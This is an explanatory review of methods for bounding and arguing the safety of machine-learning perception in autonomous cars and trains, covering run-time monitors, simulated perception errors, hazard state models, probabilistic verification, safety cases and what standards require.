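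Kläs and colleagues show how estimates from operation can enter the calculation for their stop-sign component, which may miss a sign without warning with a probability of at most 0.002. A test alone says nothing about use outside the intended conditions, and it ignores the warnings that a run-time monitor can give. The extended formula is

P(miss without warning) ≤ p · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − e)

Here p is the upper bound on the miss probability from the test, and o is the probability that the component operates outside its intended conditions. The monitor detects at least a share d of the misses, and a separate check detects a share e of the out-of-scope uses. Kläs and colleagues assume that every undetected use outside the intended conditions leads to a miss. They add the evidence step by step:

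| Evidence included so far | Test must show a miss probability of at most |
|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| Monitor detects at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| GPS detects nearly all use outside Germany, half of the out-of-scope cases | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

The monitor's 30% is itself a lower bound, at 99.99% confidence, from a test in which it flagged 85 of about 200 missed signs, or 42.5%. This kind of evidence weakens as the model improves and misses fewer signs. If a better model missed only 20 signs and the monitor flagged nine, a similar share, the lower bound would be only about 11%.

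The formula does not account for false warnings. A monitor that flagged every image would detect all misses and make the calculated risk very small, but the car would stop at every junction or keep handing over to the driver. A developer therefore also needs to limit how often the monitor gives false warnings.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares sensor data with the data used in development. Czarnecki and Salay describe one that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers a warning. Other monitors compare the statistics of recent inputs with those of the test data or check that sensor values stay within fixed limits.

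Developers can measure the false-alarm rate of such a monitor because they have plenty of familiar images. If they set the limit so that 1% of familiar images exceed it, a monitor checking ten frames per second will raise 360 false alarms per hour, though many will come in clusters. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images.

Developers cannot measure the detection rate, because they would need a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, and no such sample exists. A monitor that flags 95% of images with electric scooters may flag a much smaller share of images with overturned trucks. Kläs and colleagues conclude that developers can compare these monitors with one another but cannot state an absolute detection rate. They recommend using the monitors as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to count them in a quantitative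 argument. The GPS check is an exception, because developers can estimate how often it works.

Detecting unfamiliar images also differs from detecting wrong outputs. A woman in a dark coat barely changes an image taken at dusk, so an autoencoder could rebuild the image almost perfectly without her and give no warning.

### Correcting perception at run time

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra) describes a method that uses the uncertainty to change the controller's input, rather than only to issue a warning. The method works out which real situations could have produced the current perception output and gives the controller the most dangerous one. If perception places the vehicle ahead at 30 metres, but past errors suggest it could be anywhere from 22 to 36 metres away, the controller uses 22 metres.

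Miao and colleagues drove a simulated car for three hours on three road shapes in 20 kinds of weather. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived values for the distance to the vehicle ahead, the position in the lane and the heading. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running the network repeatedly on one perception output gives a range of possible true states. A risk function then ranks these states by risk, which rises as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane.

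Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, and the true state must always be in the set of possible states. The first condition held in all 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The second held for 91.2% of the test data.

Without correction, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. With correction, it completed 33 of these safely, in an average time only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated range, so the proof did not apply.

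The results also differed greatly between the steering controllers, although all three used the same perception and the same correction:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

A supplier therefore could not state a recovery rate for the correction alone. The scenarios also involved a car following a single vehicle, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help with a pedestrian whom the perception system misses altogether. The correction can shift a known vehicle's estimated position closer, but to protect the woman in the dark coat, the system would have to treat an apparently empty road as possibly occupied, which means driving slowly enough at dusk to stop for someone it has not yet detected.

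## What can models of the whole vehicle add?

Driving slowly at dusk makes perception easier by giving the detector more time to find a pedestrian. Suppose the detector can detect a pedestrian from at most 50 metres away and the car brakes at 5 m/s². At 50 km/h the car needs 19 metres to stop, which leaves 31 metres, or 22 frames at ten frames per second, in which to detect her. At 30 km/h the car needs only 7 metres to stop, which leaves 51 frames.

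Perception also affects the car's speed. If the car misses the woman for half a second at 50 km/h, it is seven metres closer to her when it takes the next image, and has not slowed down. If it had detected her and braked, it would have slowed to 41 km/h by then. Multiplying an average error rate by an average share of dangerous situations cannot capture this effect, because both averages depend on what the car has just done. A model of the whole vehicle follows perception, planning and motion step by step.

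### Simulating errors instead of sensors

A driving simulator knows where every object is. To test a planner realistically, it has to supply an object list with the mistakes that a real perception system would make. It can render camera images and lidar points and run the real software on them, but this takes a great deal of computing, and the rendered data may differ from real data. A perception error model skips this step. It takes the true objects and returns a list that perception might have produced:

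perceived objects = true objects + errors

The planner reacts to this list, the simulated car moves, and the error model draws new errors for the new positions. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* used errors set by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated them from recordings instead.

They replayed the nuScenes recordings through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and compared its output with the labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones, using rings 10 metres wide and sectors of 30 degrees, and split each zone into four levels of visibility to account for occlusion. Each combination of zone and visibility level has seven parameters. Two describe a Markov chain that switches between "detected" and "missed", and five describe the errors in distance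 and direction when the system detects the object.

The chain's probabilities come from counting. Suppose in one zone the system loses a detected object by the next label in 30 of 600 cases, and a missed object stays missed in 45 of 60 cases. The chance of losing an object is then 5%, and the chance that a miss continues is 75%. In the long run, the system would miss one object in six in that zone. Many zones contain few objects, so the researchers smoothed the estimates. A zone without data takes the average of its neighbours' values, and a zone with plenty of data keeps its own.

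Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three such models, for a front camera, for lidar, and for camera, lidar and radar together. They put each into a simulator with Apollo's planner and ran three scenarios 500 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they treat as being as serious as a collision:

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
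|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the camera model, the car detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as with the other models, but it failed because large position errors kept it from predicting the collision. Adding a vehicle ahead made the pedestrian scenario safer because the car drove more slowly, an effect that multiplying separate rates would not have predicted.

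At 95% confidence, 500 runs without a near collision show only that near collisions happen in fewer than 0.6% of runs of that one scenario.

### Does the error model behave like real perception?

Piazzoni and colleagues' demanding test for an error model is whether the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Developers who fitted the error model to a simulated sensor can run the car with the error model and then with the perception system in the same simulator, and compare its behaviour. Those who fitted it to real recordings need physical tests. A simpler but weaker check is whether the simulated errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones.

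That check has to include sequences of errors. A two-state chain underestimates how often very long misses occur when some objects are much harder to detect than others. The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so they don't record what happens in between.

The zones depend only on position and visibility, so a woman in a dark coat has the same chance of detection as anyone else, or even a truck, at the same spot. The error model only changes or removes real objects, so it never produces a ghost. Developers would have to add ghosts separately to study unnecessary braking.

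### Adding fog, rain and darkness

Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, link camera errors to the conditions that cause them. The team, from Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the software company Zenseact, built a Bayesian network with three causal paths:

- Fog, distance and droplets on the lens reduce contrast, and darkness adds noise. A contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 is too low for detection, while one above 6 is normally enough.
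- Rain and hot air blur the edges of an object, so its size and distance appear wrong.
- When two vehicles overlap in the image, the software may discard one box and enlarge the other.

At each step, the network reads the weather, light and positions from the simulator, calculates the probability of each error and randomly alters the object list. Fei and colleagues tested a driver-assistance function in three scenarios. In darkness, the function repeatedly lost a stationary car ahead but slowed almost exactly as it did with perfect perception. In fog and rain, its speed also stayed nearly the same, although its acceleration fluctuated. In the third scenario, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another in front of it. The camera model sometimes merged the two into one wide object that seemed closer than it was, and the car braked unnecessarily.

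The smooth driving in darkness may depend on how the simulation generates misses. As described, the network does not use earlier misses to generate later ones, so detection gaps are long only when conditions stay bad. A controller that handles short gaps may not handle the persistent misses of a real detector.

The probabilities are based on physical relationships and engineering assumptions and have not yet been calibrated with real sensor data. Fei and colleagues conclude that their modelled errors bring simulation significantly closer to physical behaviour, but they show no comparison with physical tests. For now, the method can show how a controller reacts to a given error, but not how often that error will occur in fog.

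### Road hazards as states

Simulating individual scenarios is slow when accidents are rare. A state model describes driving as a sequence of jumps between a few conditions, without tracking the vehicle's exact path. The vehicle spends a random amount of time in each condition, and one condition is an accident, which ends the sequence.

Researchers at City, University of London and Intel began with motorways. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, define a hazard as a situation in which the car could reach the vehicle ahead within five seconds. Their main states, leaving out false alarms, are:

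| State | Average duration | Chance that it ends in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 18 s | 0 |
| Hazard perceived at once | 4.2 s | 0 to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hazard overlooked | 0.8 to 3.2 s | 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazard perceived late | 3.6 s | 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first two durations come from the highD recordings of human drivers, although the model's exponential distributions do not fit those data well. Tests of a lidar detector gave a rough range for the third duration. The accident probabilities in the last column are assumptions.

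If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and the car always responds correctly to the others, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours is almost 2%. If perception overlooks five in 10,000, it is 8%. But if the car also responds wrongly to one correctly perceived hazard in a million, the probability rises above 80%.

The car meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours and overlooks 150 of them. If about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 causes an accident, the expected number of accidents from overlooked hazards is 0.016. But the car perceives nearly all the other hazards, and one wrong response in a million produces 1.5 accidents. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that overlooking a hazard is almost harmless. If one overlooked hazard in a hundred led to an accident, perception errors and wrong responses would cause the same number of accidents. At one in ten, perception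 errors would cause ten times as many as wrong responses.

Popov and colleagues also found that how long the car overlooks a hazard has no visible effect on safety, and they suggest that developers need not estimate this time precisely. But the model makes this result inevitable, because the chance of an accident in the table is the same however long the hazard goes unnoticed. By contrast, in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example, the length of the interruption determines whether there is a crash.

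### The intersection study

The newer study *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) adds speed and location. Its model has eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection or on the open road between intersections, whether it drives faster or slower than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking. A braking state represents a hazard. The model counts an accident as serious if it happens in a fast state and minor if it happens in a slow one.

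The rates for moving between the eight states come from recordings of human drivers. Nobody measured the failure rates of perception or of the driving policy, which here means the planner together with its safety monitor. The researchers assumed values for these and varied them to see which matter most. They first let only one of the two parts fail:

| Assumed failure | Serious accident in 9,100 hours | Minor accident |
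|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

(The paper gives no unit for the policy's failure rate, but the results fit a rate per hour spent braking.)

The model also shows where perception failures do the most harm. At high speed, an overlooked hazard adds more risk on the open road than at an intersection, and at low speed the reverse is true. A developer who trusted these figures would start by improving detection on fast, open roads.

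In a final set of ten experiments, both perception and the driving policy could fail. The results fell into two groups, depending on whether the driving policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ when it had correct information. The quality of perception made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues conclude that, for the values they chose, the driving policy has the dominant effect on safety.

With those values, perception misses at most one hazard in 10,000, and a late detection makes the policy at most 1,000 times as likely to fail. If late-detected hazards last about as long as others, perception failures can add no more than about 1% to the risk in any of the ten experiments.

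These experiments also assume that no accident happens before the car notices the hazard. An earlier set did not make that assumption. In those experiments, the probability of a serious accident was 1.8% with the less reliable driving policy and 0.6% with a policy that failed a tenth as often. If the policy had caused all the accidents, the second figure would have been 0.18%. The difference implies that overlooked hazards caused more than three quarters of the risk in the second case, so a better driving policy can make perception the larger source of risk.

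Even the traffic part of the model does not reproduce the recordings. Each transition's rate depends on how long cars stayed in a state before making it, but not on how many cars made it. In the recordings, cars driving fast at an intersection without braking made 3,111 transitions to other states, and only 2 of these were to fast braking at the intersection. If the transitions compete at the rates in the paper, this one occurs about a quarter of the time in the model.

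A developer with better data could correct these rates. But Popov and colleagues acknowledge that with enough accident data to estimate all the parameters, counting the accidents directly would give a more precise result. They think the model is most useful early in design, for dividing a failure budget among subsystems and predicting how safety might change in another country. The intersection study is useful for such early work, but it does not show that perception matters less than planning in a real car.

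### Bounding the chance of an unsafe outcome

Simulations and state models estimate how often a system fails, whereas probabilistic verification is meant to give a guaranteed limit on that rate. The usual obstacle is that no formula describes every image the camera could record. Verification methods therefore replace the camera and the neural network with an abstraction, a simpler model that should allow everything the real system might do.

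Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, proceed in three steps:

1. They divide the possible states, such as positions and speeds, into small tiles. In each tile, they record many outputs of the perception system and calculate a range for the probability of each output. If 20 of 200 position estimates fall in a particular tile, the true probability is between about 6% and 15% at 95% confidence. The actual ranges are wider because the method allows for the many possible outputs. The known controller and equations of motion then determine which tiles the vehicle can reach next.
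2. A program called a model checker searches all these possibilities for the worst case. It picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and the least favourable next tile, and returns a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle meets its safety requirement.
3. Before the system enters a new environment, the researchers collect new perception data there. Using Bayesian inference, they calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities still lie within the old ranges.

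The first two steps give a guarantee such as 95% confidence that at least 70% of trips are safe. The third step adds the confidence that this guarantee still applies in the new environment.

In the first case study, which involves no camera, a simulated agent starts in one corner of a square with sides of 12 units. It has 100 steps to come within two units of a target near the opposite corner without touching the far walls. It knows its own position but receives only noisy estimates of the target's position. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. The model checker guaranteed a success probability of at least 69% from the starting corner and at least 84% from a point much closer to the target.

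The agent reached the target in all 1,000 test runs. The guarantee is much lower because the abstraction also allows movements that never happen. Only about a fifth of its transitions occur in the real system. The guaranteed probability also depends heavily on tile size. It was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide. For half-unit tiles, the paper gives 99.98% in this comparison but 69% to 84% in its main results, and does not explain the difference.

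In the second case study, a small car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model checker guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two starting points, but both are easy. At one, the car is already climbing towards the goal at top speed and needs only about four more steps.

### When the abstraction no longer holds

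To test the third step, Peper and colleagues changed the noise in the first case study so that the estimates of the target's position were consistently off to one side. The guarantee from the original environment was a success probability of at least 58%:

| Shift in the estimates | Actual success rate | Confidence that the abstraction still applies |
|---|---|---|
| None (four tests) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
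| 2.45 units | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.70 units | 17.6% | 0% |
| 3.00 units | 2.5% | 0% |

The guarantee was wrong in all ten shifted environments, and the validation step detected this each time. But every shift was larger than the two-unit radius around the target, so the agent was bound to have trouble. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments still matched the abstraction. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method detects a gradual change, such as a slightly dirtier lens.

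The confidence figures are medians over all tiles, so half of the tiles have lower values. The confidence that every tile still fits its ranges can be no higher than the lowest of these values. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result, but those tiles may be the dangerous ones for a car.

The method also assumes that the environment varies independently from one step to the next, so it underestimates how often the detector misses the same person many times in a row. The validation step would not detect this, because it counts how often each output occurs and ignores the order. As printed, the procedure calculates ranges only for outputs that occurred in the samples, so it also seems to treat a rare error as impossible if it did not appear among 200 samples.

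The number of tiles grows quickly with the number of variables. A model of a car and one pedestrian needs at least five variables: the car's speed, the distance between them, the pedestrian's position across the road, and her speed and direction. Dividing each variable into 20 steps gives 3.2 million tiles, and 200 images per tile would make 640 million in total. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the most obvious limitation and suggest using finer tiles only where they are needed.

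### Verifying with generated images

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, instead of a table of errors, to bound the size of perception errors in each part of the state space. It then calculates an area that, with high confidence, contains the vehicle at every step, and checks whether that area touches an unsafe region.

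A network that controls the vehicle directly from images produces no position estimate whose error could be limited. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a second network that generates exactly one image for each state, so that a verifier can analyse the whole loop. Using one image per state keeps the calculated limits tight, but the model cannot represent both a dark coat and a light one at the same spot. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) allows a range of images for each state and calculates limits that cover them all. Both guarantees apply to generated images and hold on the road only if real images affect the controller in the same way.

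Neither realistic appearance nor matching outputs are enough to establish that. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares which parts of a real image and its simulated counterpart a model relies on. In 426 of 2,880 cases (15%), the simulation appeared faithful but the model relied on markedly different parts of the two images. This rate was modestly but significantly higher than expected by chance. As with a detector that relies on visible legs, such a difference could lead to misses on the road that do not occur in simulation. The paper recommends the comparison as an inexpensive way to choose scenes for real-world testing, but warns that a good match does not certify the simulation.

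## Should a safety case rest on a number?

A safety case, or assurance case, is a document in which the developer argues from evidence that a car is safe enough to sell. The argument is needed because a test result or simulation does not establish this by itself. The safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "the car detects pedestrians in time", and the context in which it applies, such as rural roads by day. The argument then divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report, can support each of them. A good safety case also explains how much confidence each step deserves.

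*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, uses a common definition under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. Developers usually draw the argument as a tree. It looks like a fault tree, but most safety cases have no rule for calculating the strength of the top claim from the evidence below it. As *The missing link* points out, such an argument is hard to make rigorous when its steps rest on informal reasoning.

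### From emergency braking to test images

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector, published along with its software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects the detection if the detected region looks unlike the training data, to keep the car from braking when no pedestrian is there.

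The context is deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who is upright. One branch of the argument runs as follows:

1. The car brakes automatically if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
2. Perception identifies the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
3. Within 50 metres, perception misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of images.
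4. Within 80 metres, in 99% of sequences of five images, it misses the pedestrian at most once.

The evidence at the bottom of the safety case is a test on simulated images of three people who were not in the network's training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. A related branch of the case addresses limiting false detections.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
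|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. But the limit for sequences changed between the requirement and the test. The requirement as written allows more than one miss in 1% of sequences, and the complete component misses more than once in 2.3% of them.

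The anomaly detector is necessary because the network alone produces too many false detections. But the detector also rejects real people, which raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The published counts for each group show that more than 90% of the additional misses involve the construction worker. Those counts imply that the component misses him in about 9% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The average stays below the limit because the component rarely misses the other two.

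Partly hidden pedestrians are another weak point. The complete component misses them in 22% of the images that show them, but those images make up only 0.5% of the pedestrian images in the test, so they hardly affect the average.

Borg and colleagues adapted the 7% limit from earlier research rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of accidents. They then checked by simulation whether the car braked. It braked as soon as the radar gave its warning in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and it also passed 25 slightly altered versions. Even if these had been 50 independent encounters from real traffic, the car's true rate of failing to brake could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

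In two of the 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian even though the perception system met its requirement. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hardly slowed down. The other started 15 metres away. Meeting the requirement therefore does not guarantee that the car detects everyone in time to stop. Borg and colleagues stress that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

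### From the test to the road

Burton and colleagues give the safety case a second layer, the confidence argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. They mark six points where the main argument needs this support:

- The assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system are valid.
- The performance required of the model is sufficient for the safety of the whole system.
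- The training process and the choice of model are suitable.
- The training data are sufficient.
- The test data are sufficient.
- The test results support the claimed performance.

The last two points concern the step from a measurement to performance in use, which Burton and colleagues write as an implication. In simplified form, it is

test result on the sample > test target ⇒ probability of correct behaviour in use > required probability

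A test establishes only how the system performed on the test sample. To infer from this that the system is safe in use, the developer has to show that the sample can reveal the relevant faults and that it represents the conditions of use. The developer also has to show that the measure correlates with performance in use and that the result extends to inputs outside the sample, including conditions that nobody has identified as a problem.

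SMIRK's 3.2% miss rate depends heavily on this step. The simulated pedestrians walk or run at four speeds, and those crossing the road do so at seven angles, starting from ten distances. This grid covers the intended conditions systematically, but real pedestrians don't choose these combinations equally often. Borg and colleagues also report that hardly anything in the scenery varies apart from the clouds, so the test contains few of the objects that a detector might mistake for a person on a real road.

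Burton and colleagues find similar weaknesses in test datasets generally. A test set may have the same biases as the training set, and even a representative one can leave out rare but critical cases. They therefore recommend combining several evaluation methods that make up for some of each other's limitations.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) sorts the evidence into four categories. The first is a direct estimate of the remaining failure rate. The second covers specific weaknesses, such as brittleness when the image is blurred. The third is evidence that design measures worked, for example that adding images of construction workers reduced the number missed. The fourth is the same kind of evidence for runtime measures, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector.

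It is not clear how to combine these categories. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in one test and also passes a robustness test, there is no established rule for how much the second result should raise confidence in the first. Both tests may have used the same images, in which case treating the results as independent would overstate the evidence. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) leaves the question of how to combine correlated evidence to later work.

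### A fixed target and the best that is practicable

Kläs and colleagues build on a 2021 structure that divides the top of the safety case into two claims. The first is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated confidence level. The second is that developers have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle).

Suppose an automated forklift must recognise when a worker signals that it may go first. The dangerous error is detecting a signal the worker did not give. The target might be at most one such error in 10,000 cases, based on how often human drivers make the same mistake.

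The two claims need different evidence. Experiments during training and analysis can support only the ALARP claim, because developers use the results to improve the model. They might try new settings while the error rate keeps falling at reasonable cost, and record when the improvement levels off. This gives them a reason to stop without a universal rule for how long to train a network. The numerical claim needs a separate test with new data. If developers use that test to improve the model, they need another test set to show that the new model meets the target.

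Specification and operation matter for both claims. A wrong specification can make the target too lenient and direct improvements at the wrong problem. During operation, new recordings can help reduce the risk further, and monitoring can show that the forklift is now being used in conditions the test did not cover.

Neither claim can replace the other. If the best available recogniser misreads one stop sign in 200, its developers may have done everything practicable, but the car would still regularly fail to give way. A model may also meet its target while its developers leave easy improvements undone, which would breach ALARP.

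The ALARP claim is hard to establish for trained models because engineers have little evidence about which safety measures work best. The point where improvement levels off also depends on the metric they track. If SMIRK's developers tracked only the average miss rate, they could stop improving the system while it still missed the construction worker too often. The numerical claim has a clear answer, but only for the conditions represented in the test.

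### The dispute over numbers

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* argues that trained models, unlike traditional software, will require statistical arguments about their remaining failure rates. Developers of traditional software can aim for a program without errors and point to methods that make errors unlikely. A pedestrian detector will always make some errors, so its developers have to state in the safety case how many are acceptable and how many they expect. Kläs and colleagues also argue for a numerical target, and they include run-time monitors in the calculation because testing alone may not be enough to show that a useful system meets the target.

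The opposing view is that a precise figure can hide assumptions nobody can check. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* warns against moving from qualitative to quantitative arguments without a sound logical foundation, though it still proposes metrics tied directly to safety goals. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* goes further and calls it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. On this view, the natural alternative is process evidence, meaning records of how carefully people specified, built, reviewed and tested the system. ISO 26262 relies on such evidence for conventional software.

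Supporters of a number can reply that process evidence loses much of its force when the software is a trained network. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe three reasons, based on earlier research in aviation:

- Reviewers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements. They cannot do this for one of a network's millions of parameters.
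- Testers of ordinary software check which parts of the code their tests have run. In a typical network, a single random image can run most of the code, so this check reveals little.
- Reviewers can read ordinary code and look for mistakes, but reading a network's parameters tells them almost nothing.

As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. One set might cover people beside the track in low sun. Reviewers could then trace a requirement to data and test results, though not to individual parameters. There is still no generally accepted way to measure how thoroughly a test exercises a network's internal structure.

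The sceptics can also reply that a numerical claim depends on process evidence, such as records showing that people checked the labels and kept the test images out of training. Even a 99.99% confidence level accounts only for chance in sampling, so the result can still be misleading if the test images came from roads unlike those where the system will be used.

SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Reviewers from several organisations formally inspected its requirements and data specification, but the limit for sequences still changed from 1% to 3% in the test. Outsiders can find this discrepancy because the safety case contains numbers. However, the problem with the construction worker appears only in the counts for separate groups, not in the average miss rate.

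It seems better to keep the number and use process evidence to defend its assumptions. Without a number, a developer can list many sensible precautions and still leave open whether the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million. But if the developer cannot support an assumption, such as independence between two sensors, the safety case should state how bad the result would be without it. If the developer then cannot show that the system meets the target, they can restrict the operating conditions or lower the speed.

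### What standards and regulators ask for

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard also calls for acceptance criteria and validation targets, which the developer can translate into limits for perception, but it does not specify those limits.

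Other documents mostly follow the same pattern:

| Document | What it asks for | Failure limit for perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Acceptance criteria and validation targets for hazards | Left to the developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for AI elements and evidence that they are met | Left to the developer |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025), on automated driving | A safety argument for the whole driving system | Left to the developer |
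| UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products | A safety case, with indicators to monitor in use | Left to the developer |
| EASA guidance on machine learning (2024), for European aviation | Performance metrics that fit the safety assessment of the aircraft | Left to the applicant |

Under ISO/TR 4804, the technical report that ISO/TS 5083 succeeds, an automated vehicle had to be demonstrably safer than an average human driver and also free of unreasonable risk. The report recommended both quantitative and qualitative arguments, so it took neither side in the dispute.

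Some regulations contain numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires sensors to detect at least 46 metres ahead for speeds up to 60 km/h, but this minimum range does not limit how often perception may miss something within it. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole vehicle, not for perception alone.

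It is reasonable to let developers set the limit, because the right value depends on the speed, the planner and the other sensors. But two companies can then meet the same standard with very different limits, so an assessor has to examine how each company derived its limit as well as whether the detector meets it.

### Autonomous trains

Railways are further behind on standards for machine learning. Thomas and Conrad report that the European railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. They expect railways to adapt methods from cars and aircraft. Aviation's planned process standard for certifying AI, ED-324, was delayed and had not been published by January 2025.

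European railway law allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The developer can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. No accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. That leaves mainly explicit estimation, perhaps with the human train driver as a reference.

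The resulting targets differ widely. One analysis that Thomas and Conrad cite assigns automated driving functions to levels from SIL 1 up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate. Demonstrating that limit with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent encounters without a miss, compared with 300 million pedestrian encounters for the car in the earlier SIL 3 example.

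A different human baseline could change the target again. Simple approaches assume that a train driver makes one error in 1,000 hours, which leads to strict requirements for perception. But Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis of railway accidents that found drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. They often cannot detect the obstacle early enough to stop. By that measure, a system that prevented 30% of such collisions would match a human driver.

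Even with a more lenient target, Thomas and Conrad do not expect a single trained model to be enough for most safety-critical uses. They propose checking its output against conventional software, a second model of a different kind, or maps and position data. They also advise writing the safety case alongside the design. If the case shows that the evidence for one detector will be too weak, engineers can add a second channel before they settle on the architecture.
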